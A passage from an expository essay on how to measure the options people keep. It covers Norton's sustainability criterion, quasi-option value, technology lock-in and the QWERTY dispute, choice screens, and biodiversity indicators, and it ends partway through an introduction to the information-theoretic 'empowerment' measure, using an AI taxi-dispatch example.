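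Economists can also reply that wealth buys options, which is why Page's guest might leave money. Suppose a resident's transport budget rises from $3,000 to $4,000 a year. If prices stay the same and nothing goes off the market, the resident's new option set contains everything they could buy before, and more. Income is therefore a good guide to whether a household's options have grown when it gets a pay rise and nothing else in the town changes.

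Technology often changes what is on sale and what people earn at the same time. Once the tram has gone, a non-driver with an extra $1,000 can take more taxis but can't buy a tram ride. Restoring the tram would require a collective decision, and drivers might vote against paying for it. It also matters who holds the wealth and in what form. Much of the town's new wealth is in private cars, which are of little use to people who can't drive.

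A whole generation can pay to replace more than one resident can. Page points out that Germany and Japan lost more than a generation's worth of capital and rebuilt it rather quickly, but that neither could have survived without energy and metals, domestic or imported. A richer town could likewise lay new tram tracks if its residents agreed to. A council could therefore use wealth as a rough measure of options in the case of the tram, provided it checked what rebuilding would cost and who would have to agree. It could not do the same for a species of fish that died out when the road builders drained its only lake.

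## What does Norton's sustainability criterion require?

Under Bryan Norton's criterion of sustainability, the extinction of the town's fish can count as a loss, because the criterion concerns the choices later people will face, not how rich or satisfied they will be. In *Ethics and sustainable development*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Sustainable Development*, Norton derives the criterion from a simple picture of how living things adapt to their surroundings.

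### From survival to a range of choices

In this picture, individuals experience their environment as a mixture of opportunities and constraints. Some of their choices let them survive and have children, who then make choices in slightly different surroundings, partly because of what their parents did. If everyone in one generation uses up too much and creates no new opportunities, the next will find it harder to survive.

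Norton combines this with hierarchy theory, which ecologists use to describe systems within systems. Each system is at least ten times larger than the ones inside it, and the larger ones normally change more slowly. A farmer can plant a different crop every spring, but the soil may take decades to wear out and centuries to recover. The slow systems determine what later generations can choose, and people who damage them may not notice in time. Norton's example is the forester Aldo Leopold, who set out to rid public land in the American Southwest of predators. When the deer ran out of food and starved, Leopold regretted wiping out the wolves and blamed himself for not having learned to "think like a mountain".

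In the *Handbook of Sustainable Development*, Norton calls a set of behaviours sustainable if and only if practising it in generation m "will not reduce the ratio of opportunities to constraints" that individuals in the later generations n, o and p will encounter.

So far this is only a description, which a biologist could apply to beavers. Norton turns it into a moral standard by adding the premise that having a range of choices is good for free human beings. On that premise, a generation that lowers the ratio takes something valuable from its successors. Norton also says that it is good for future people to have a constant or growing set of choices, and bad to impose "crushing constraints" on them.

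In this step, "opportunity" shifts from a biological meaning, something that helps people survive and have children, to a moral one, an alternative that a free person might want. A society in which everyone grows rice the same way could last for thousands of years with hardly any choice of how to live. Someone could therefore accept all of Norton's biology and still deny that people owe their successors a range of choices. That duty needs separate support, such as Wall's argument that people need options in order to control their lives.

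The premise of Norton's chapter resembles what Amartya Sen calls the opportunity aspect of freedom, meaning people's real chances of achieving what they value, though the chapter doesn't cite Sen. The philosopher Clark Wolf sets out Sen's own definition of sustainability in *Intergenerational Justice and Equality* (2021). That definition requires people to preserve, and where possible expand, the freedoms and capabilities of those alive today, without compromising later generations' ability to have as much freedom or more. Norton's definition covers only later generations. A government that kept its present citizens poor while preserving every option for their descendants could satisfy Norton's definition but not Sen's.

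### Chesapeake Bay

Norton's main example is Chesapeake Bay, a large estuary on the US east coast. By the 1970s its water was growing cloudy, and the underwater grass at the base of its food web was dying. Officials had mostly been looking for toxic substances and for pollution from identifiable places, such as factories and sewage works. A detailed study by the Environmental Protection Agency found a slower and more serious threat. Nitrogen and phosphorus were washing into the bay from farms and gardens throughout the area its rivers drain. They clouded the water, fed blooms of algae and left the deep water short of oxygen.

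Much of this pollution came from people with no direct stake in the bay. Pennsylvania's farmland drains into it, but the state has none of its coastline. According to Norton, residents began to think of the bay as a whole watershed, and states cooperated to reduce pollution throughout it. Norton credits residents' love of the bay as much as the science. The study showed how large the problem was, and their affection made them willing to act.

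Norton concludes that people tending their lawns and going about their work had together been reducing the ratio of opportunities to constraints for later generations, but neither lists those opportunities and constraints nor estimates the ratio. The case is good evidence that a community can miss a slow problem by watching too small an area, but much weaker evidence for the ratio. If a state limits how much fertiliser farmers may use, for example, it keeps crab fishing possible for later generations but also constrains their farmers. Finding out whether the ratio has risen would require weighing the crab fishers' opportunity against the farmers' constraint, and the definition provides no way to do that.

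### Calculating the ratio

Suppose people today have six opportunities and three constraints, a ratio of 2. The table compares them with three possible later generations.

| Generation | Opportunities | Constraints | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Later, first case | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Later, second case | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Later, third case | 10 | 6 | 1.67 |

A policy that led to five opportunities and two constraints would pass Norton's test with a higher score than today's, even though people would have fewer opportunities than they do now. A policy that led to ten opportunities and six constraints would fail, even though people would have four more opportunities than they do now. Both results conflict with Norton's reason for the criterion, which is that a constant or growing set of choices is good.

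Using a ratio also determines how much each constraint matters. With six opportunities and three constraints, removing one constraint raises the ratio from 2 to 3, and so does adding three opportunities. Norton gives no reason why one constraint should count as much as three opportunities. The ratio is also undefined if people have no constraints. Subtracting constraints from opportunities would avoid these two problems, but it could still hide the loss of an opportunity, because five minus two is the same as six minus three.

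The numbers also need units. One could take a fixed list of things people might do and count each open item as an opportunity and each closed one as a constraint. The ratio then rises exactly when Steiner's measure does, and has the same weakness. Suppose the town is rebuilt for cars over a generation. The drivers' ratio rises from 1 to 1.67 if the list has eight ways of getting around, but falls from 4 to 0.67 if all cars count as one. The rebuilding would therefore meet Norton's criterion for drivers only under the first description.

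Another possibility is to count obstacles such as laws, prices and mountains as constraints, but these differ enormously in how much they prevent. For example, one law might bar people from ten occupations, while another might only close a single car park on Sundays.

### Whose opportunities count?

Norton's definition refers to the ratio that "individuals" will encounter, but it doesn't specify whether that ratio must be maintained for each person or only on average. In the rebuilt town, with eight ways of getting around, the non-drivers' ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.14, but the average for all 100 adults rises from 0.88 to 1.21. The town therefore meets the criterion on average, but not if every group must do at least as well as before. The stricter reading would account for the harm to non-drivers, but it would also rule out almost any large change, because nearly every change takes options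 away from someone, as happened to typesetters when newspapers bought computers. *Intergenerational Justice and Equality* points out that Sen's definition is similarly unclear about trade-offs between people who are better off and people who are worse off.

Population growth creates a further difficulty. Imagine a lake that can support ten fishing households. A generation of ten households passes it on to a generation of twenty, so only half of the new households can live by fishing. Each has fewer opportunities, even though the older generation damaged nothing. If the criterion covers decisions to have children, the older generation acted unsustainably, and it could have improved its score by having fewer children.

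Taken literally, the definition would even permit a practice that left no later generation, since nobody would be there to encounter a lower ratio. Norton would not accept this. Norton (1992), in *Sustainability, Human Welfare, and Ecosystem Health*, required that human life be able to continue indefinitely, that individuals be able to flourish and cultures to develop, and that human activities not destroy the health of the environment around them. Those conditions exclude extinction, but they don't follow from the ratio.

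The ratio does avoid one problem with adding up everybody's freedom. A government could increase that total by increasing the population, even if nobody had more choice. Wolf observes that Sen's wording does not rule this out. Under Norton's criterion, doubling the number of people while each keeps six opportunities and three constraints leaves the ratio at 2.

The word "reduce" also needs a baseline. Suppose the ratio is 2 today and new medicines would raise it to 4, but some practice holds the rise to 3. Later people would have a higher ratio than people today, but a lower one than they would have had without the practice. Norton's diagram of the model shows one generation's environment beside the next's, which suggests comparing later people with people today. The wording of the definition fits the comparison with and without the practice at least as well. The criterion is also strict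 about time, because it refers to several later generations. If restoring a bay meant closing its fishery for thirty years, the generation that grew up without fishing might have a lower ratio, and the restoration would fail even if everyone born afterwards had more choice.

### The "Grand Simplification"

Norton thinks it would be a mistake to respond to these faults by going back to measuring wealth. He calls the reasoning behind Robert Solow's view the "Grand Simplification". According to this reasoning, nobody knows what later people will need, and resources can replace one another, so all we can do is compare levels of welfare over time and try not to leave our successors worse off.

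In the *Handbook of Sustainable Development*, Norton argues that although we may not know what people will want in 200 years, we can expect them to want many opportunities to adapt to their surroundings as they see fit. Carter similarly argues that people have reason to want options they can't yet see a use for. Solow could reply that wealth also prepares people for unknown needs, so the disagreement depends mostly on whether later people will be able to buy what they have lost.

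In 1992 Norton argued that defining sustainability only by welfare assumes a "Principle of Infinite Intersubstitutability", the idea that people can always replace any resource they exhaust. Norton's example was the passenger pigeon, a North American bird that hunters drove to extinction. Around 1900, an economist could have counted the profits from hunting it as a benefit to later generations, who could invest the money in other sources of protein. Someone who thought the pigeons irreplaceable would have called their extinction a harm that nothing could compensate for.

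Both descriptions are accurate. People who want meat can eat chicken instead, but people who want to see a flock of passenger pigeons have no substitute. Whether the bird can be replaced depends on how we describe the option it provided, so Norton's objection to measuring wealth faces the same problem as counting options, which is deciding what counts as a single option.

Solow's view was also less extreme than the principle Norton attacked, because it made exceptions for a few irreplaceable things. Giovanni Ruta and Kirk Hamilton, who defend measuring wealth in the next chapter of the same handbook, concede that their method cannot account for irreplaceable assets, such as the oceans' role in regulating the climate. So both sides accept that some losses cannot be compensated for, but they disagree about how many. Norton's charge that economists assume perfect substitution is unfair to Solow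 and to Ruta and Hamilton, but anyone using their figures does have to check that assumption.

### Adaptive management and the safe minimum standard

Norton intended the ratio as what the chapter calls a "schematic definition" rather than a formula. Each community fills in the blanks with criteria and goals that reflect its own needs and values. It does so through adaptive management, a way of managing natural systems by experiment, for which Norton lists three features. Managers faced with uncertainty take reversible actions and study the results before deciding what to do next. They model a problem on several scales of space and time. They also start from a particular place, with its own ecology and politics.

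A community using this method would choose several indicators. Around Chesapeake Bay, for example, it might track water clarity, the area of underwater grass and farm incomes, and revise the list as it learned more. Following the philosopher John Dewey, Norton treats a claim that something is valuable as a hypothesis, which people test by acting on it and seeing whether experience supports it. Norton's *Sustainable Values, Sustainable Change* (2015) rejects fixed objectives for the distant future in favour of experiment and gradual learning. According to the economist Richard Howarth, Norton holds that people can often define sustainability reasonably precisely for a particular case by deliberating about how to balance the values of everyone involved.

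Ruta and Hamilton object that several indicators may not yield a verdict. They ask whether a society is sustainable if it becomes more equal while losing natural resources. Norton would let the community decide, but its members may not agree. *Sustainable Change in a Fractured World*, a discussion of Norton's work, argues that where political and social divisions are deep, people may also need to consider how a problem has been framed and who counts as part of the public. Norton accepts that people with different interests may not even agree on what the problem is. The people with the most at stake may also be unborn, so a community could unanimously choose indicators that suited only its living members.

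Experiments have another limit, since nobody can try out the extinction of a species and then undo it. For such cases Norton turned to the safe minimum standard of conservation, a rule that the economist Siegfried Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed in 1952. It tells people to protect a resource as long as the cost is bearable. Norton sorts risks to later generations by how severe and how reversible the effects would be:

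| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience | Compensate later people | Compensate later people |
| Catastrophe | Compensate, with enough money and know-how to reverse the damage | Protect the resource if the cost is bearable |

Filling every rubbish dump, for instance, might force later generations to give up disposable nappies and wash cloth ones. Norton regards that as a loss people can make up for. A climate that changes too fast for civilisation to survive is at the other extreme. The categories have no sharp boundaries, and the more someone doubts that resources have substitutes, the more cases they will place in the bottom right of the table.

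Scale matters as well as severity. Norton sees nothing wrong with one farmer clearing a wood to plant wheat, provided the land is not steep and the neighbours don't all do the same. If most of them do, they may create a dust bowl. Norton would apply the safe minimum standard where scientific models show a realistic way that catastrophe could happen, even an improbable one, and would expect those who want to take the risk to show that it is safe.

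This rule is easier to use than the ratio and does not depend on it. An official could apply it to the bay's underwater grass without counting anyone's opportunities. But it requires a judgement about which costs are bearable, and the people who pay to protect a resource may judge that differently from those who would later lose it.

### Wolf's assessment

Wolf assessed Norton's criterion in 2018 alongside the views of Solow, Sen, John Rawls and John Stuart Mill, and concluded that no conception of sustainability, including Norton's, is free of problems. Wolf also distinguished the criterion from the method of adaptive management, describing the method as a way of using a conception of sustainability when making decisions, not a conception itself.

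If Wolf is right, good procedure cannot make up for a poor criterion. A forestry department could run careful, reversible experiments for decades solely to maximize timber production. Norton's chapter, written before Wolf's assessment, suggests the answer that experience corrects people's goals as well as their methods. Leopold, for example, began by wanting more deer and ended by defending wolves. This answer is plausible when the people who set a goal live to see the results, but it fails when the harm appears a century later, because they are no longer alive to learn from it.

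Wolf's *Intergenerational Justice and Equality* also argues, against Solow, that passing on merely equal opportunities may mean passing on today's poverty and injustice, which is far less than justice requires. A generation that inherits a ratio of 0.5 and hands on 0.5 may be doing the same. Wolf also proposes that people can reasonably reject any principle that deprives them of necessities to give others things those others don't need. By that standard, replacing clean water with a new kind of entertainment would be a serious wrong, even though Norton's ratio would stay the same, at six opportunities to three constraints.

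Norton has not abandoned the project. In the *Bryan Norton Interview* (2025), he recommended both of his books on sustainability when asked what everyone should read.

### From an ecosystem to a technology

Nothing in the definition limits it to nature, since a "set of behaviours" could include building motorways or using a particular kind of software, but Norton developed it for natural systems. In *A pragmatist epistemology for adaptive management*, an essay in a book on ethics for a technological culture, Norton (2002) still described sustainability in terms of stewardship of resources and the systems that generate them. Someone who wanted to use the definition to judge a technology would have to change several things.

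The most useful idea to keep is that slow systems set the choices available within fast ones. In the rebuilt town, a resident might replace a car every ten years, but the street plan could last for centuries. An evaluator who compared only this year's cars would make the same mistake as the officials who watched Chesapeake Bay's factories and overlooked its watershed. With technology, though, a system's size is a poor guide to how fast it changes. A software company can change overnight what millions of people can do, while one small hospital may take years to retrain its staff. The evaluator would have to find out which parts change slowly rather than assume the largest ones do.

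A technology also has no natural state to return to. Norton could judge an ecosystem's integrity partly by whether it kept the species that had historically lived there, but keeping the original switchboards would not be a sensible test of a telephone network. The evaluator would have to compare the technology's effects with those of a stated alternative, such as keeping a town's tram while allowing more cars. New options also matter more for technologies than for ecosystems. Norton mentions creating opportunities only briefly, but that is often a technology's whole purpose, so an evaluator should record what people gain as carefully as what they lose.

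The evaluator should drop the ratio. They could instead report how varied and accessible each group's options are, and identify a few kinds of option that nobody should lose, such as a way to reach a doctor. The safe minimum standard would apply only to those options. If the town could keep a basic tram line for $20 per adult a year, most people would call the cost bearable. The town should then keep the line if closing it would cut some residents off from the hospital and nobody could realistically build another line. The evaluator should also include people alive today, because a technology can remove their options within a few years.

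Deciding who chooses the indicators may be the hardest change. In the Chesapeake Bay, the watershed's boundary made it possible to identify whose actions affected the water and who therefore had to take part. A payment system has no comparable boundary, since its users may live in fifty countries and it also affects shopkeepers and customers who never agreed to use it.

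## What is lost when a technology choice is hard to reverse?

In Norton's adaptive management, people who are unsure about a choice start with something they can undo. But undoing a choice and delaying one both have drawbacks, so people need a rough idea of how much keeping a choice open is worth. Economists developed a way to calculate this in the 1970s. Others have since studied how technologies become hard to replace, which is a different and more disputed problem.

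### Quasi-option value

Quasi-option value is the extra value of delaying an irreversible choice when more will be learned later. The idea goes back to two papers about building on land, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974). Henry considered a ring road that would run through public forests around Paris. Both papers showed that the common practice of replacing uncertain benefits with their averages and comparing those leads planners to build too readily, even if they don't mind risk.

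Suppose a council could close a tram line and lay a road over it. The road would save $10 million straight away. After that everything depends on the price of fuel, which the council will know in five years. There is an even chance that the road brings a further gain of $40 million and an even chance that it brings a loss of $60 million, all in today's money. Once the road is down, the tram can't come back. In millions of dollars, building now is worth:

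10 + 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = 0

If the council waits, it gives up the first 10. If it learned nothing by waiting, building later would be worth 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, so it would never build, and waiting would be worth 0. But if it finds out the price of fuel first, it can build only if the news is good, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which here is $20 million − $0 = $20 million. A planner who compared averages would build if the immediate saving exceeded $10 million, while one who expected to learn by waiting would require more than $30 million.

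Investors use a related figure, real option value, which measures only how much more waiting is worth than the best choice available without it. If the immediate saving were $25 million, building now would be worth $15 million and waiting would still be worth $20 million. The quasi-option value would still be $20 million, but the real option value would be $5 million.

The result depends on the road being permanent. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, points out that reversibility is a matter of degree. If the council could restore the tram for $25 million to avoid the $60 million loss, building now would be worth 10 + 20 − 12.5 = $17.5 million, only $2.5 million less than waiting. If restoring the tram cost less than $20 million, building at once would be the better choice.

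The value of waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. The price of fuel will become known whether or not anyone builds a road, but people often discover what a technology does only by using it, so a council may not learn this by waiting. Delay can also do lasting damage. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of climate policy, where waiting avoids spending that can't be recovered but allows further irreversible warming.

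Estimates of quasi-option value are few, and they disagree. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait and learn was worth more than 75 percent of what respondents would pay for the clean-up.

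None of this measures freedom of choice. If the bad outcome were a gain of $5 million instead of a loss of $60 million, the council would build regardless of what it learned, so the quasi-option value would be zero even though residents would lose the same tram. As with Arrow's formula for flexibility, an option adds to quasi-option value only if it might turn out to be the best one. The choice being valued is also the council's. A $40 million gain could combine a $50 million gain for drivers with a $10 million loss for people who can't drive, and the calculation would be the same.

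### How adoption closes alternatives

The council's road is irreversible from the day it opens, but many technologies become hard to reverse only gradually, as more people adopt them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) provides the standard model of how this happens.

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half of them are of type R, who like A better, and half are of type S, who like B better. Economists say that a technology has "increasing returns" if it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, perhaps because its makers learn from experience or because users gain from sharing a system. Suppose everyone gets 10 from the technology they prefer and 5 from the other, plus 2 for each person who has already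 adopted it. One run might go like this:

| Arrival | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | Adopters of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 5 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | S | 7 | 10 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | R | 12 | 7 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | R | 14 | 7 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | S | 11 | 12 | B | 3 and 2 |
| 6 | R | 16 | 9 | A | 4 and 2 |
| 7 | R | 18 | 9 | A | 5 and 2 |
| 8 | S | 15 | 14 | A | 6 and 2 |

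The eighth person prefers B but chooses A, because A's lead of three adopters is worth 6 and the preference for B is worth only 5. From then on everyone chooses A. If the three S types had arrived first, B would have had a lead of three. The next person, an R type, would have got 11 from B and 10 from A, and so would have chosen B. All eight would have ended up with B, although five of them preferred A.

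With these numbers, each technology has an even chance of winning, and the contest lasts nine arrivals on average. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical treatment, also covers groups of unequal size. If 60 percent of arrivals prefer A, its method gives A about a 77 percent chance of winning, so the less popular technology would still win almost a quarter of the time.

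In Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the first version of the model, two technologies with diminishing returns share the market whatever order people arrive in. Hydroelectric power, for instance, gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first. People then switch to whichever technology is behind. Two technologies with increasing returns can also both survive if those returns level off early enough.

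The technology that wins may be worse for everyone. Suppose all adopters are alike, and technology A is worth 10 plus 1 for each earlier adopter, while technology B is worth 8 plus 3 for each. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. The eleventh gets 20 from A, but would have got 38 from B if the first ten had chosen it. A government could have prevented this by paying the first person just over 2 to take B, because B would then have been worth 11 to the next person and A only 10. After ten people have adopted A, the government would have to pay the next four people just over 12, 9, 6 and 3, a total of a little more than 30, before B could compete without subsidy.

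Arthur reached the same conclusion about road and rail freight, which can each get cheaper as their traffic grows. A small subsidy to the one that has fallen behind does nothing, and a large subsidy may drive out its competitor.

The model leaves out some ways of escaping a bad result, since nobody in it can wait or own A or B. A company that owned B and knew how good it could become might sell it at a loss to the first few customers, in effect paying the subsidy itself. That makes lock-in to a much worse product less likely when the better one has a rich owner. This helps less when the better technology is a tram line or a public standard.

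A measure of welfare might not show that anything had gone wrong either. The eighth person in the table gets 15, more than either of the people who chose B. But that person has lost an alternative close enough in value to be worth considering, and if B's makers then go out of business, nobody can choose B at all.

### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known supposed case is the keyboard. David (1985) describes in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* how the typewriter inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to prevent jams between the metal bars that carried the letters. The arms maker Remington began manufacturing Sholes's machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and rival machines were appearing, some of them without such bars. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

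David gave three reasons why QWERTY was hard to replace. First, a typewriter was useful only with a typist who knew its keyboard. Second, as employers bought more QWERTY machines, more typists had reason to learn the layout, which made the machines more worth buying. Third, people found it hard to retrain, while manufacturers could change the layout of their keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. August Dvorak and William Dealey designed another layout in the 1930s, but it never displaced QWERTY, even though US Navy experiments in the 1940s had apparently shown that the extra speed would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

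Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Three ergonomic studies they cited found the Dvorak layout 2.3 to 6.2 percent faster. The Navy's figures also look much weaker because Dvorak himself, then a lieutenant commander, ran the 1944 study and wrote it up, according to Galbraith and Kay (2025) in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. A US government test of 20 typists, published in 1956, found no case for switching. The encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that the retrained typists in that test needed 100 hours of training to regain their old speed.

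If retraining takes 100 hours and the new layout is 5 percent faster, a typist has to type for roughly 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 hours to make up the lost time. At four hours a day, that is 500 working days, or about two years, compared with the Navy's figure of ten days. A young typist might still gain over a career, but few occasional typists would. If the layout is no faster, nobody recovers the 100 hours. The 1956 test included only twenty typists, too few to tell whether the layout is a few percent faster or no faster.

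Galbraith and Kay also dispute the claim that QWERTY was an accident. On early typewriters, bars next to each other tended to jam, so Sholes needed neighbouring bars to carry letters that seldom occur together. The text of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi* contains 146 letter pairs that could cause a jam with QWERTY, and 2,358 that could with Dvorak's layout. This is good evidence that Sholes chose well, but little evidence of whether his layout still suits a laptop, which has no bars. Arthur thought lock-in most commonly happens when people adopt a technology for sound reasons and can't easily leave it once conditions change.

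Wide use doesn't show whether a lasting standard is good or whether people are stuck with a bad one. To find out, researchers would need a comparison of the alternatives for today's uses, run by people who don't profit from the result, and an estimate of the time, effort and money needed to switch, to set against any gain. The best evidence would be what people do when switching gets easier, especially beginners, who have nothing to unlearn. David mentioned that the Apple IIc computer had a switch that turned its keyboard into a Dvorak one, and doubted that people would use it often. Almost any computer can now do this in software, and QWERTY still dominates. That counts against the idea that the difficulty of switching alone is holding people back from something much better, but it isn't decisive, because beginners still learn on whatever keyboard is in front of them.

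The two sides mostly disagree about welfare, that is, whether people would type faster if history had gone differently. Whether people have lost an option is a separate question. In 1900, a typist who had learned another layout would have struggled to find an employer with a matching machine, so that alternative was hardly accessible, however good QWERTY was. Today, someone who wants to use Dvorak's layout can switch to it in a minute and only needs the hundred hours to learn it.

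This dispute also mattered to regulators. *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 2013) traces how claims about lock-in entered competition cases, most famously the one against Microsoft.

### Switching costs and choice screens

A switching cost is whatever a person must give up to switch from one product to another, such as money, files, contacts or hours of practice. It is one of the few signs of lock-in that an outsider can observe. Regulators sometimes change it, which lets everyone see the effects.

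In 2010, under a settlement with the European Commission, Microsoft began showing European Windows users a screen where they could choose an alternative to Internet Explorer, the Microsoft browser that came with Windows. A faulty update left the screen off more than 15 million computers between May 2011 and July 2012, and the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for the failure. Mozilla reported that daily Firefox downloads fell by 63 percent to a low of 20,000 while the screen was missing, then rose to about 50,000 after it returned.

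The alternative had already been free and a few clicks away, so a list of the available options would have shown no change. Yet showing people a choice screen seems to have more than doubled the number who downloaded it. Mozilla had an interest in the result, and some people who downloaded the browser may not have kept using it. Still, the error was unplanned, so this before-and-after comparison is more informative than most. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to offer similar screens for browsers and search engines.

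A small response to a choice screen is harder to interpret. In a 2025 experiment on web search in the United States, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues made Google users actively choose a search engine, which raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. The researchers also paid some users to try Bing for two weeks, and 33 percent of those who accepted wanted to keep using it afterwards, so the small response does not show that people simply prefer Google. Those who wanted to keep Bing had misjudged how much they would like it, rather than being held back by the trouble of changing a setting, and they could not have learned this from a list of search engines.

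A regulator can't measure lock-in by the effect of a choice screen, because the screen removes the effort of finding an alternative but doesn't change a user's habits, saved passwords or beliefs about quality. The regulator could get a better estimate by varying these factors separately, as Allcott's team did, or by asking people how much they would need to be paid to switch.

### An official indicator of options

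Switching costs concern alternatives that people can already name. Conservationists face a harder version of the problem, because a species may turn out to be useful in a way nobody has thought of. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which advises governments on nature, lists "maintenance of options" as one of 18 kinds of contribution that nature makes to people. In its 2019 global assessment, IPBES used phylogenetic diversity and species' chances of survival as indicators of it.

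Phylogenetic diversity, which the biologist Daniel Faith proposed in 1992, is the total length of the branches connecting a set of species on the evolutionary tree. Suppose two trout species separated 5 million years ago, and their shared ancestor separated from the ancestor of a lungfish 100 million years ago. The branches are 5 million years long for each trout, 95 million for the stretch the trout share, and 100 million for the lungfish, which adds up to 205 million. Losing one trout reduces the total to 200 million, while losing the lungfish reduces it to 105 million, though each is a loss of one species. The measure works like Nehring and Puppe's, with each branch as an attribute and its length as the weight.

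The reasoning is that species that have evolved apart for longer differ in more ways, so a set with longer branches on the evolutionary tree should contain more features that someone might one day need. Florent Mazel and colleagues tested part of this in 2018, using data on the traits of mammals, birds and tropical fish. On average, sets chosen for the greatest phylogenetic diversity had 18 percent more variety in their traits than randomly chosen sets, but in over a third of comparisons they had less. The indicator therefore works fairly well across many decisions but is a poor guide to any single one.

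An indicator based on the evolutionary tree has an advantage over quasi-option value because nobody has to guess what a species such as the lungfish will be worth. IPBES concluded, without putting a price on any species, that nature's contribution to keeping options open had declined since 1970, as had most of its other contributions to people. An equivalent indicator for technology would need a substitute for the tree. Shared ancestry is a reasonable stand-in for similarity among fish, but a tram and a bus have no common ancestor, and two apps built by strangers may do exactly the same thing. The indicator also ignores who can reach an option, so a fish that lives only on one company's land adds as much as one in a public lake.

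### Collingridge's dilemma

In Arthur's model, the payment needed to put the better technology, B, ahead rises from just over 2 at the start to more than 30 after ten adoptions. But at the start the government had little reason to pay, because A looked better and nobody had used B. The British technology-policy scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, people can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

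Evaluators should therefore measure options more than once, starting before a technology spreads. Its effects are still unknown then, but that is the only time to record what people already use, what it costs them and how well it works. Ten years after a tram closes, for example, few people will remember which trips they made on it.

Later measurements should look for signs that the alternatives are becoming harder to choose. Market share is a late sign. In the run of Arthur's model above, A had won by the time the seventh person chose, but B still had two of the seven adopters, a 29 percent share that would worry few regulators. The eighth person's choice was a clearer sign, because that person chose A despite preferring B. Evaluators could look for such choices by asking new users which product they would have picked if both had been equally widespread. They could also check whether switching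 was becoming more expensive.

Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. But staying flexible can also mean giving up benefits. Typists and employers gained a lot from sharing one keyboard, and a government that maintained five layouts in case QWERTY proved a mistake would have lost much of that gain. Sometimes, though, flexibility is cheap enough to buy, and quasi-option value then helps set a limit on the price. Suppose the council could leave the tram's trackbed intact beside the new road, so that bringing the tram back would cost only $10 million. Building the road at once would then be worth $25 million (10 + 20 − 5), compared with $20 million for waiting, so the council could pay up to $5 million to protect the trackbed without doing worse than by waiting.

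## How can the options a person retains around an AI system be computed?

The council could put a price on keeping the tram's trackbed because it had only a few plans to compare and one unknown, the cost of fuel. An AI system that acts for someone every day affects too many choices for that method. Some computer scientists therefore model a person's surroundings, including the AI system, and calculate how much the person can still bring about.

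Suppose Maria can't drive and gets around the rebuilt town by asking an AI system to send a taxi. Depending on the day, she wants to go to the hospital, the library, the market or a friend's house. The system might offer a direct service, which takes her to the hospital or the library, whichever she asks for, but nowhere else. Or it might offer a shared service with two taxis. One goes to either the hospital or the library, and the other goes to either the market or her friend's house. The other passengers decide which of its two destinations each taxi goes to, and both are equally likely. The shared service can take Maria to more places, but she can't be sure of reaching any particular one.

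### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a general-purpose goal for artificial agents, so that designers would not have to write a new one for each task. They noticed that sugar is useful to a bacterium, status to a chimpanzee and money to a person in much the same way, by giving them more options. Players of the board game Othello also do better on average if they keep more moves available. But counting possible actions would not measure those options accurately, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several.

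Klyubin and colleagues instead treat an action as a message that the agent sends to itself through the world. If A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, the information that A carries into S is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S given A)

where H is entropy in bits. The first term is how uncertain S is before anyone knows the action, and the second is how uncertain it still is once they do. Empowerment is the largest value that I(A; S) can take under any way of choosing actions, whether or not the agent ever acts in that way.

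In a deterministic world every action has exactly one result, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all N results the agent can reach are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ N. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of futures the agent can reach and tell apart, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in a survey also called *Empowerment*. Their example is a maze where an agent can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. On open ground, two steps allow 25 sequences of actions but lead to only 13 different squares, so empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. In the middle of a long corridor one square wide, the agent can reach only five squares, so empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.

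In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks situations as the cardinality rule does. The problem of individuation remains, but the agent's sensors now determine whether two actions count as one option or two. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand, which counts as one option if the agent only sees the page and as two if it also feels its hands. If a driver in the rebuilt town can tell a petrol car from a diesel one, going from four ways of getting around to five raises her empowerment from 2 bits to 2.32, even though she can no longer walk anywhere.

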